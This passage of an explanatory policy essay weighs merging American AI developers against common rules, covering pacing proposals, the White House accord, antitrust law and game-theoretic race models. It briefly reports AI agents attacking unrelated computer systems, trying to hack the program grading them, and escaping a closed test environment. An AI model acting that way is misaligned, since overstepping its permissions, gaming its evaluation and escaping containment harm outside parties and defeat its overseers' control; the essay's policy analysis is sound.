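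They are unsure how merging would affect the race with China. They think it depends mainly on the size of the American lead, which pooled chips could widen. They concede that going faster now could, as supporters of merging hope, allow a longer pause later, at the most valuable time, between AI reaching human level and becoming superintelligent.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the United States would reach human-level AI in 24 months and China in 31, and that merging American developers would save the United States six months.

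| | US reaches human level | China reaches human level | Longest US pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody merges | Month 24 | Month 31 | 7 months |
| Only the US merges | Month 18 | Month 31 | 13 months |
| Both merge and gain equally | Month 18 | Month 25 | 7 months |
| Both merge and China gains more | Month 18 | Month 22 | 4 months |

If the United States always waits until China is about to catch up, China's progress determines when anyone goes further. A merger brings human-level systems six months sooner whether or not China responds. If China ignores the merger, it still catches up in month 31, so the pause is six months longer. If China matches the merger, the pause is no longer than it would have been, and everyone has six fewer months to prepare.

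Hadshar and Davidson list other things that could cancel the benefit. A large project would probably be more bureaucratic, and with fewer independent developers there might be fewer new ideas. This would slow the project too early, before the dangerous stage, and so shrink its lead. China might also try harder to steal the models, or try to delay the project, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Politicians who had created the project to beat China might refuse to let it pause, however long its lead.

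The note's firmest conclusion on merging is that nobody should be very confident it would be good. Its best guess is that merging is "probably net bad", mainly because of the concentration of power rather than racing. It does say that racing between the United States and China "would probably intensify", but it uses this to argue that merging would do little to prevent an AI takeover. Critics who cite the note as proof that a merger would worsen the race overstate its claim.

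Hadshar and Davidson also give seven ways in which their guess could be wrong:

- Perhaps only a single project could protect its models from theft.
- Governments might fail to regulate separate companies, so that harmful racing between them continued.
- China might not speed up as much as America did, because it lacked chips or because the American merger went surprisingly well.
- Somebody might design a single project that sold its services widely and could not be used for a coup. They have seen no convincing design so far.
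- The danger of an AI takeover, or of world-ending technologies spreading, might outweigh the danger from concentrated power. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, which is lower than many people's estimates.
- A very good single project might turn out to be achievable, or the achievable versions of separate development might all be bad.
- A merger might be more or less inevitable, in which case people should work on making it a good one.

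They devote an appendix to the last possibility. A common argument is that training will become so expensive that only one developer can survive. They reply that if AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two developers could split the revenue and both cover their costs. Governments will want close involvement but could get it through contracts, much as the commission proposed.

Whether China can keep up matters most for the race. Anyone confident that it can't has good reason to expect a longer lead from merging, but not to assume that the merged project would use that lead to improve safety. Hadshar and Davidson would rather improve both a single project and separate ones than choose between them, because they think the difference between a good and a bad version of either is larger than the difference between the two. A single project could, for instance, do only basic training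 and safety tests and let private companies adapt and sell the models.

### Could the project be cooperative?

Supporters of merging can reply, as some did in 2024, that Washington could present the project as one for all of humanity. A race between states follows from telling the project to beat China, not from having one project. The case for nationalisation in Schneier on Security, for example, is that if financial markets gave up on the companies, national laboratories under democratic control would preserve their benefit to the public.

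This reply would work only if the project had political support that did not depend on fear of China. A president who announced such a project would still have to ask legislators who wanted an American victory to fund it.

China would also have to believe the announcement. Katzke and Futerman describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does, but would rather race than be the only one holding back. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let *p* be the chance that the other side holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so a government should hold back whenever *p* is more than one in nine. That threshold is encouragingly low, but it depends on the values assigned to each outcome. If the lone racer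 gets 9 instead of 2, the threshold rises to one half. If it gets more than 10, the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, and each side should race even if it is certain that the other won't.

Katzke and Futerman also give a case in which a government that cares only about survival would race. The government puts the chance of losing control of its own superintelligence at 10 per cent and the chance that China will build one if it does not at 20 per cent, and it considers the two outcomes equally bad. Evidence that lowered the second estimate below 10 per cent would change its choice, but better intentions would not.

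So the reply works only if each side can verify what the project is training and when it has stopped. From Beijing, a project meant to benefit humanity would look much like one meant to win, with the same chips, researchers and guarded buildings. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could tell what a superintelligence project was doing because it would look very different from civilian AI and have few ties to the rest of the economy. At present, frontier development is closely tied to the economy, since companies sell the same models that they use to develop the next ones. A merger might make inspection easier by moving the most advanced training to a few known sites, but the security needed against Chinese spies would also tend to keep out Chinese inspectors.

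Finally, the restraint would have to be mutual, as AEI insists, and the two governments show some signs of being willing to talk. In September, concern about catastrophic risks put AI at the top of the agenda for the coming meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). By November the two countries were moving forward with a formal dialogue on AI and an emergency channel for reporting incidents, the subject of Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026). Neither step by itself limits what either country may build, and the two governments did not have to merge their developers to get this far.

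## The case for separate developers under common rules

Some people agree that rivalry makes AI companies less careful but think this can be fixed without a merger. If every developer in a bloc had to pass the same tests, or stop at the same level of capability, a careful company would no longer lose ground to a careless one. The companies would keep their own chips, staff and secrets, so nobody would create the large, well-funded project that critics of merging fear.

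Common rules can be laws or promises that companies make to one another. In the autumn of 2026 the leading American developers tried to negotiate such promises. By early December they had agreed on outside checks of their safety work but not on a limit on how fast they develop AI, and American competition law may forbid them from agreeing on such a limit on their own.

### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

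*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. First, since about the summer, AI systems had been doing more of the work of building their successors, which drastically sped up progress. Second, in what Amodei calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

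He does not want to stop training. He writes that a pause made little sense when others called for one in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Researchers can learn more from today's models, and he thinks an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

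- Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Bank supervisors who work inside banks are his precedent.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

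Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators immediately and asked governments to require the same of its rivals. Amodei warned that some coordination between companies would be "legally challenging" and would need government support.

The evaluators matter because a company will only hold back if it believes that its competitors are holding back too. Rivalry has already limited what evaluators can publish. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the research organisation METR, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". OpenAI therefore has to rely on METR's conclusions about much of what happens at Anthropic. If the two companies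 merged, they would have no reason to hide such things from each other.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes that the public should be able to track how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how a company divides its compute.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Musk both responded favourably to the September essay. That month, Altman also told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. Hassabis's Google DeepMind was already working on safety with Anthropic and OpenAI.

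Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but he doesn't think the industry should police itself. He also points out that Anthropic is currently winning. An agreed slowdown would tend to preserve the companies' ranking when it began, which gives those trailing Anthropic a reason to want different terms, even if Amodei is sincere.

The White House preferred cooperation without new rules. It already had a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier systems, which supported an executive order of 2 June, but had not published it. On 9 September, policy advocates used the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to ask President Trump to publish the framework. An unpublished framework can help the government learn about new models, but it does little to assure one company that another is being careful.

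### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI train frontier models, while the sixth, Nvidia, is best known for selling the chips. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of controls and audits. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether they break into other systems. An internal team should check that the monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds. An external auditor should assess the controls, and an independent committee of the board should receive reports from everyone involved.

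These layers address the risk that executives will ignore internal safety warnings. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside such warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Under the accord, a team with such a warning could take it to a board committee instead of relying on the executives.

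The accord could also slightly reduce commercial racing. Audits take time and money, so a company that takes them on alone is at a disadvantage. The five main American developers promised to take them on together. But the accord sets no limit on speed, creates no new regulatory requirements and has no penalty for breaking it. Trump called it "morally binding". The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards, and the text leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law.

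The signatories disagreed about what the accord had achieved. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

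### Limits on capability

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits on AI development (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

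A language model gives a probability to every word (or fragment of a word) that might come next. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the word that came next, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. If a model always gave the right word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity would be 8, as if it were picking at random from eight words. A lower perplexity means better predictions. Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text.

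Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November. The limits would restrict how far AI may exceed people, and could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. A developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. Constantin noted that OpenAI did not propose where to set it, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

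OpenAI argued that without shared rules, careful companies would fall behind. It had stopped training and testing its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a closed test environment, and said that stopping came "at a real competitive cost". Altman and Brockman want to limit the race without eliminating competitors. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they defended competition, partly because it "helps prevent a concentration of power".

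Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), welcoming the proposal and publishing Anthropic's own loss figures. This was a small success for voluntary cooperation. Pachocki had accepted that his figures would give "competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*), and Anthropic published its own within about two weeks.

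But Kaplan doubted that loss could serve as a limit by itself, because it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing well. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A limit on pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Companies could also use the wait to find better training methods, and then advance suddenly when the limit loosened.

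Companies might also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that somebody could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. The model would assign almost no probability to words containing a Z, so it would get a terrible perplexity score on ordinary text and look safely weak. They still think a perplexity limit would be good, and harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety argument, but they prefer other ways of slowing down.

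One alternative is to cap the compute that companies use to make their models more capable. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose a definition of what should count towards such a cap. Companies would have an incentive to relabel capability research as safety work or product development, so the definition errs towards counting too much. Counting everything a company does would be simplest and hardest to evade, but it would leave no uncapped compute for safety research. Westover and Sheffield therefore exempt some narrow kinds of safety and product work, and would drop those exemptions if they proved too hard to judge.

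### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

American law treats a decision by one company differently from an agreement between several. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a deal between competitors to restrict what they sell is one of the clearest examples. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to release no better models until June, their customers could argue that the companies had conspired to withhold a better product. If the two had already merged, the delay would be a single company's decision, and it could generally hold back its own model for as long as it liked.

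The legal check on a merger comes earlier, when the authorities decide whether to challenge it, and they might well try to block one between two leading developers. Even so, it is odd that a temporary safety agreement could be illegal while a merger that permanently ended competition between the same companies could be lawful once it had passed review.

Good intentions may not protect an agreement among AI companies to slow down from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court replied, in effect, that competitors may not defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful, and that changing this policy is up to Congress. AI companies defending a slowdown agreement would be relying on a very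 similar argument.

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company), the Associated Press reported. They alleged that public support for slowing AI development by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The subscribers need to show an agreement existed, and several executives publicly praising the same idea is weak evidence of one. But even a failed lawsuit can discourage companies from talking to each other.

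Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman replied that safety work need not wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce published the views of antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Altman and Amodei can both be right, because they may have different kinds of cooperation in mind. Companies can probably warn each other about a dangerous training method without much legal risk, since this doesn't restrict what anyone sells. A shared ceiling on capability carries much more legal risk. Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal as one that laboratories could adopt "individually". A company is on safer legal ground if it sets its own limit and keeps to it whatever its rivals do, but that kind of promise does least to end racing. A company worried about its rivals wants to promise "I will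 stop if you stop", which looks most like an agreement.

The Defense Production Act offers developers one way to limit their antitrust risk. It protects companies from some claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has approved. Federal officials used the act in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. But Congress designed it mainly to help industry produce what the country needs, so a court might not let it protect an agreement to produce less.

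A law that binds every developer would be more secure than a deal among them, because the companies would be obeying an order. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined such a law in November. The law would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without people in control, and would control the pace of frontier AI development more generally.

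### Designs between separate companies and a merger

Some designs centralise only part of AI development. The one closest to a merger, a version of an idea that Hadshar and Davidson raise, is a single project that would only pretrain one large base model, test it for safety and license it on equal terms to every approved company. The companies would turn the model into products and compete for customers, and the project's charter would forbid it to sell anything itself.

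A shared base model project would end the race to build the largest base model and the pressure to release one untested. It would also save companies from paying for nearly identical training runs. Companies would still compete for customers, which most people want, but they could also still rush to make the shared model more capable through reinforcement learning. Judging by GPT-4o and o3, that is a large omission. The project could take over the heaviest reinforcement learning as well, but the more it took over, the more it would resemble the full merger it was meant to avoid.

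Another design lets companies train their own models but requires permission for large runs. A central body would set a threshold in computing operations, and a company planning a run above it would submit its safety plan and the test results from its previous model. The body could approve the run, refuse it or demand more safeguards. Careless companies would gain nothing by trying to start a very large run early, since they could not start it without approval.

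Competition would continue below the threshold, and this matters more as training methods improve. Suppose the threshold is 10<sup>27</sup> operations and the same amount of computing achieves twice as much each year. After three years, a run just under the threshold would be as effective as one of 8 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations is today. This is a serious problem if efficiency gains are a very large part of the present acceleration, as a METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz says. The body would have to keep lowering the threshold, against the wishes of companies that had planned around it. It could also cap the research share, the fraction of a developer's compute that goes to making models more capable, but then it would need inspectors to see how companies used their chips.

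Nick Bostrom's proposal would change who profits from winning the race. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he suggests that private companies should develop AGI under rules set by their host government, with shares open to investors worldwide, including other governments. He compares this model with a Manhattan Project and with international laboratories, and sees an advantage in using existing companies, stock markets and property law.

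Wide ownership can weaken the reason to race. Suppose a pension fund owns a tenth of each of two AI companies, and $100 billion in profit will go to whichever wins. The fund receives $10 billion either way, so it gains nothing if one company cuts corners to beat the other, and it loses if their race causes a disaster. Foreign governments that owned shares would also have less to fear from an American company winning.

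The managers would still want to win, for their salaries, their reputations and control over the technology. A founder who owns much of one company and none of the other would want it even more. Bostrom's model therefore reduces the financial motive for racing among investors who spread their money, but sets no limit on speed. It would also work poorly between the United States and China unless each trusted the other not to confiscate its shares. Even if the Chinese government received its dividends, it might still fear American military superiority.

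### The reply from supporters of merging

Supporters of merging can point out that every common rule so far leaves the companies some way to keep racing. If a rule limits pretraining, they can put more effort into reinforcement learning. If it limits large training runs, they can make small ones more efficient, and if it limits research compute, they can dispute what counts as research. Regulators would have to find and close each gap while the companies looked for the next one. A merged project would have no domestic rival to give it a reason to look for gaps.

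They can also say that voluntary rules tend to fail when they become burdensome. The accord requires little of its signatories, and OpenAI's preparedness policy already allows for weaker safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system. OpenAI's pause in September is evidence against this, since the company accepted a disadvantage without waiting for anyone else. But it paused after one of its own agents escaped, when the danger was hard to ignore. A company asked to stop because of an ambiguous test result would find it easier to continue.

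Amodei thinks competition can sometimes enforce good practice without rules. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This probably works for practices that are easy to adopt and attractive to job applicants. It is less likely to persuade a company to give up its place in the race, and Amodei now wants legislation.

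Legislation may come too late. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as very slow compared with AI progress. He writes that four years ago AI models could barely write a sensible line of code, and that they now do most of the programming at the biggest AI developers. A law that took four years to pass could regulate systems that nobody used any more.

This is a good argument for acting soon, but merging companies would also be slow, and a common speed limit doesn't require a merger. In September, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and heading for a valuation above $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly raising money at about $1.4 trillion. Merging just those two would require thousands of shareholders to agree, or a government willing to override them, and the new managers would then have to combine the companies' staff, chips and secrets.

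## Whether fewer competitors race less

Supporters of merging assume that a developer with fewer rivals takes fewer risks. Economists have examined this assumption with formal models. They specify what each competitor wants, then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no competitor would want to change on its own. They can't use such models to predict the chance of an AI catastrophe, but they can use them to find the conditions under which a merger would reduce it.

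In most of the models, a single developer with no rivals is safest. The results differ for two developers, which is the case that matters here because an American project and a Chinese one would still be racing each other.

### A race that careless teams can win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' safety levels don't affect these probabilities, because the race ends when the winner finishes.

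The size of μ determines how much ability matters compared with recklessness. If μ is 0.1, the least capable team can beat a fully careful rival of any ability by dropping its precautions. If μ is 10, ability usually decides the race and recklessness helps a team very little.

Each team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

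The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains ε*se*/μ. The cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team would have won anyway, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives

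*s* = μ/(*ne*) when μ is less than *ne*.

If μ is *ne* or more, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(*ne*).

More teams make the race more dangerous because each team risks less by cutting precautions. A team in a crowded race probably won't win, and its own precautions matter only if it does. Meanwhile, it gains as much as before from a little extra speed.

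The number of teams (*n*) and their enmity (*e*) affect the risk only through their product, *ne*, so a merger that halves one and doubles the other leaves the risk unchanged. Let μ = 1, and suppose five companies have an enmity of 0.4 towards one another. Then *ne* = 2, safety is one half and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. If the companies merge into two blocs with an enmity of 1, *ne* is still 2, so the risk is the same. With an enmity of 0.8 between the blocs, the risk would fall to 37.5 per cent. If enmity did not rise above 0.4, both blocs would take full precautions and there would be no risk.

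Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know more. Their formulas give these risks for the same example:

| What the teams know | Five companies, enmity 0.4 | Two blocs, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 50% |
| Only their own capability | 68% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 60% | 67% |

In both columns, the outcome is safest when capabilities are unknown. When teams know everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety is Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team and *e* is the enmity it faces. With a lead of 0.3, the leader takes 75% of full precautions if enmity is 0.4, but only 30% if enmity is 1. This weakens the hope that a merged project could use its lead to improve safety, because the same lead allows much less caution when the rival is hostile.

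Katzke and Futerman argue that bloc-level projects would be hard to hide, so two of them would probably be closest to the bottom row, where the merger raises the risk by about six percentage points.

The example is a little unfair to supporters of merging, though. It assumes that every team is equally hostile to every other, and that the merger itself creates the hostility between the blocs. Much of the hostility between the United States and China already exists, and American companies are already racing Chinese ones. A merger that ended the milder rivalries at home and left the foreign one unchanged would reduce the danger.

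In one case, having more teams is safer. When teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk is 3.0 per cent for two teams and 1.3 per cent for five. The risk is already low wherever this happens, so this case is a poor argument against merging. Armstrong and colleagues think that encouraging groups to merge is the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams.

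### When a loser can still cause the catastrophe

Even a company in third place could release an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon, or lose control of one that spreads across the internet. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a race in which every competitor ends up with a working product and the least restricted product determines the danger. In this model, two competitors are worse than three or more.

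Each of *N* competitors chooses *x*, how loosely to restrict its AI system. A looser system is stronger but more dangerous, and a catastrophe happens if the largest *x* passes a threshold that nobody knows in advance. If there is a catastrophe, every competitor loses 1. Otherwise, one of them wins a prize worth *w*. A competitor's chance of winning the prize is its *x*<sup>α</sup> divided by the sum of everyone's *x*<sup>α</sup>, where α is how strongly the contest favours the stronger system.

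A competitor that is stricter about safety than its loosest rival lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer. All competitors therefore end up as loose as the one that values the prize most.

That competitor could go further. A catastrophe would harm it just as much whether it had one rival or ten. But a small further step raises its chance of winning by an amount proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*<sup>2</sup>, where *N* is the number of competitors. This value is 0.25 for two, 0.22 for three and 0.16 for five. The temptation is greatest with a single rival, because a small advantage is then most likely to decide the contest.

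Polborn gives a formula for an example in which the danger rises steadily as restrictions loosen and the prize is a tenth the size of the loss from a catastrophe. If α is 30, so that a slightly stronger product is very likely to win, the chance of catastrophe is 42 per cent with two competitors, 39 per cent with three and 32 per cent with five. If α is 3, the figures are about 7, 6 and 4 per cent. A single developer would choose a lower risk than any of these. Mergers would therefore raise the risk until two developers were left, and only a merger of those two would lower it.

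These are the safest equilibria. There is always another in which every competitor drops all restrictions, because one competitor's restraint protects nobody when the others have none.

The advantage of having more competitors also depends on the keenest one being no keener than in a smaller group. A larger group is more likely to include someone unusually eager to win. If one of the five competitors valued the prize twice as much as in the example, the risk with an α of 30 would be 48 per cent, higher than with two ordinary competitors. But two governments might want to win much more than two companies do. If the prize were worth three times as much to them, the risk would be 66 per cent.

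The two models differ mainly in whose carelessness is dangerous. In the first, a team that expects to lose can be careless without endangering anyone, so each team feels less responsible as more teams join. In the second, any team that goes further than the rest endangers everyone, including itself. The first model fits a contest in which the earliest superintelligence ends all others. The second seems closer to the accidents of 2026, when AI agents broke into outside systems though they were far from superintelligent.

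### Why companies refuse to slow down

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) studies speed rather than care. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the "takeoff period," which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

Each company uses 5 per cent of its compute for safety research, chooses a research share *x* for capability work and serves customers with the rest. A higher research share gets the company to the end of the period sooner but leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up. Going slowly is also dangerous, because the company spends more months with powerful systems it doesn't fully understand. With Gan's numbers, the extra knowledge outweighs the extra exposure, so slowing down usually reduces the risk.

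A company numbered *n* tries to maximise

*U*<sub>*n*</sub> = *e*<sup>−*H*</sup> × *e*<sup>−*rT*<sub>*n*</sub></sup> × (Π*p*<sub>*n*</sub> + *B*),

where *e* is now the usual mathematical constant, about 2.718, and not enmity. The other symbols are:

- *H* is the total hazard that the industry creates over the period, averaged over the speeds its companies choose. The chance of getting through without a catastrophe is *e*<sup>−*H*</sup>, so a total hazard of 1.39 means a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe.
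- *T*<sub>*n*</sub> is the number of months company *n* takes, and *r* is the monthly rate at which it discounts money that arrives later.
- Π is the value of commercial leadership, which only one company can win, and *p*<sub>*n*</sub> is company *n*'s chance of winning it.
- *B* is what a company is worth if everyone survives but it doesn't win.

The earlier a company arrives, the more likely it is to win. Each month of head start multiplies its odds of beating a rival by *e*<sup>κ</sup>, where κ (kappa) measures how decisive the contest is. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a company one year ahead of two level rivals wins 55 per cent of the time, compared with a third when all three are level.

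Let *V* be the hazard that one more month of development would remove. Companies that race one another stop slowing down when

*V* = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *N* is the number of companies and π = Π/(Π + *NB*) is the prize's share of the industry's total value.

The right-hand side is the smallest benefit a month of delay must bring before a company will accept it. When one company slows down, all *N* companies become safer, so it receives only one *N*th of the benefit but bears the whole loss from its delay. It loses *r* a month by waiting longer for its money, and κ(*N* − 1)π/*N* by falling behind in the contest. Setting the total loss equal to *V*/*N* and multiplying by *N* gives the condition.

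For three companies, Gan uses a discount rate of 0.25 per cent a month and a prize that makes up half of the industry's value. The right-hand side then has three parts:

- Impatience contributes *r*, or 0.25 per cent. A company with no rivals would have this too.
- The hazard externality contributes (*N* − 1)*r*, or 0.5 per cent. It is the part of the danger from a company's speed that falls on other companies, so that the company ignores it.
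- The contest contributes κ(*N* − 1)π, or 7.5 per cent.

A racing company therefore rejects a month of delay unless it would cut total hazard by about 0.083. If a common rule set the same research share for every company, the industry would accept the delay for a cut of 0.0025. All the companies would arrive together and one would still win the prize, so impatience would be the only reason not to wait.

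### Two companies, five companies and a common rule

The main inputs come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, with three companies, an 18-month takeoff period and a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed. Gan then chose κ so that the three companies would put half of their compute into research. The 75 per cent for three racing companies is therefore an assumption. The results are how the risk changes when the number of companies or the rules change:

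| | Research share | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three companies, contest half as decisive | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Three companies under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Companies race harder when there are more of them, because each takes a smaller share of the hazard into account and has more rivals to take the prize from. Four companies already put every available chip into research, apart from the fixed 5 per cent for safety, so adding a fifth company makes no difference.

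Going from three companies to two cuts the risk by 22 percentage points. Going from two to one would cut it by another 47, because with *N* = 1 the racing condition becomes *V* = *r*, the same as under a common rule. Supporters of merging could use this to argue for a single project, but a merger inside one bloc can't reduce *N* to 1 while the other bloc is still racing.

A common rule also reduces the risk to 6 per cent, with all three companies still in business. But expecting companies to accept a 69-month delay may be unrealistic, and a rule that could delay them by at most a year would leave the risk at 47 per cent.

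Making the contest half as decisive helps slightly more than removing a competitor. The contest might become less decisive if customers could easily switch to a better model that came out later. A contest between states could be more decisive, because military superiority may be harder to overtake than market leadership. With two blocs and κ twice as high, the right-hand side of the racing condition is 9.5 per cent, so the two blocs would race harder than the three companies did.

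Restraint by one company reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. In the model, if one company cuts its research share to 0.06 per cent, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk falls to 57 per cent, and this fall is 27 per cent of what a common rule would achieve. Voluntary restraint would also be hard to keep up, because at the slow pace each company would gain by speeding up.

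Rivals are more likely to copy restraint when there are few of them. Gan shows that if one of *N* equal companies slows down a little, the others also slow down when Π/*B*, the prize divided by what a company is worth without it, is greater than *N*(*N* − 2), and speed up when it is smaller. With two companies, any prize is enough. With three, the prize must be more than three times what a company is worth without it, and with five, more than fifteen times. So even a merger that left two rivals might make it easier for one of them to start a slowdown.

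More safety work does not slow the companies either. If every company had to use 25 per cent of its compute for safety instead of 5, the risk in a three-company race would fall from 75 to 54 per cent. But the companies would divert chips from serving customers and raise their research share to 75 per cent, undoing part of the gain. For the same reason, Gan expects the White House accord's safety audits to reduce the risk without slowing the race.

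### Sharing every discovery

In the model, the race also ends if every company publishes its capability research immediately. One company's discovery then moves all of them forward together, so none gains an advantage by rushing. The hazard externality disappears too. A company's research increases the danger in the same proportion as it brings everyone's arrival closer, so the company has to weigh the whole danger against its own benefit. The companies slow down to the pace that a common rule would set.

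This result is surprising because people often expect open publication to speed up research. It holds only if companies publish everything immediately. A company that publishes three months late has a three-month head start, and one that keeps some research secret has a reason to do more of that research. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the same papers, and treats the danger as coming from misaligned AI rather than from misuse.

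A merged project would share discoveries among its own teams while keeping them from the other bloc. Separate companies could try to do the same through a private exchange, but they would have to trust one another to hand over their best work, and each additional member would make leaks more likely.

### How much depends on the inputs

A 75 per cent chance of catastrophe is far higher than most researchers expect. The median answers of AI researchers in the surveys Gan cites were between 5 and 10 per cent, although those are not estimates for development at full speed. A second version of the model starts with a 25 per cent risk at full speed, which a common rule lowers to 3.8 per cent. The gap between racing and coordination shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21, and the minimum effect required of a month's delay falls from 8.3 to 1.7 per cent.

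The reason for racing also changes. In the 75 per cent version, removing the contest alone would lower the risk to 12 per cent, and removing the hazard externality alone would lower it to 33 per cent. These reductions add up to more than the whole gap because each force makes the other worse, so each force's share depends on which you remove first. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the gap in that version and 44 per cent in the low-risk one. If the danger is lower, making it less important to come first would therefore do less good relative to making each company answer for the harm it might cause others.

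All of these figures are illustrations. The method also fails when the risk at full speed is below about 12 per cent or the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, because no value of κ then makes three companies choose a research share of 50 per cent. Companies in the model also keep the same research share throughout, so they can't race early and slow down later, as some supporters of merging want a single project to do.

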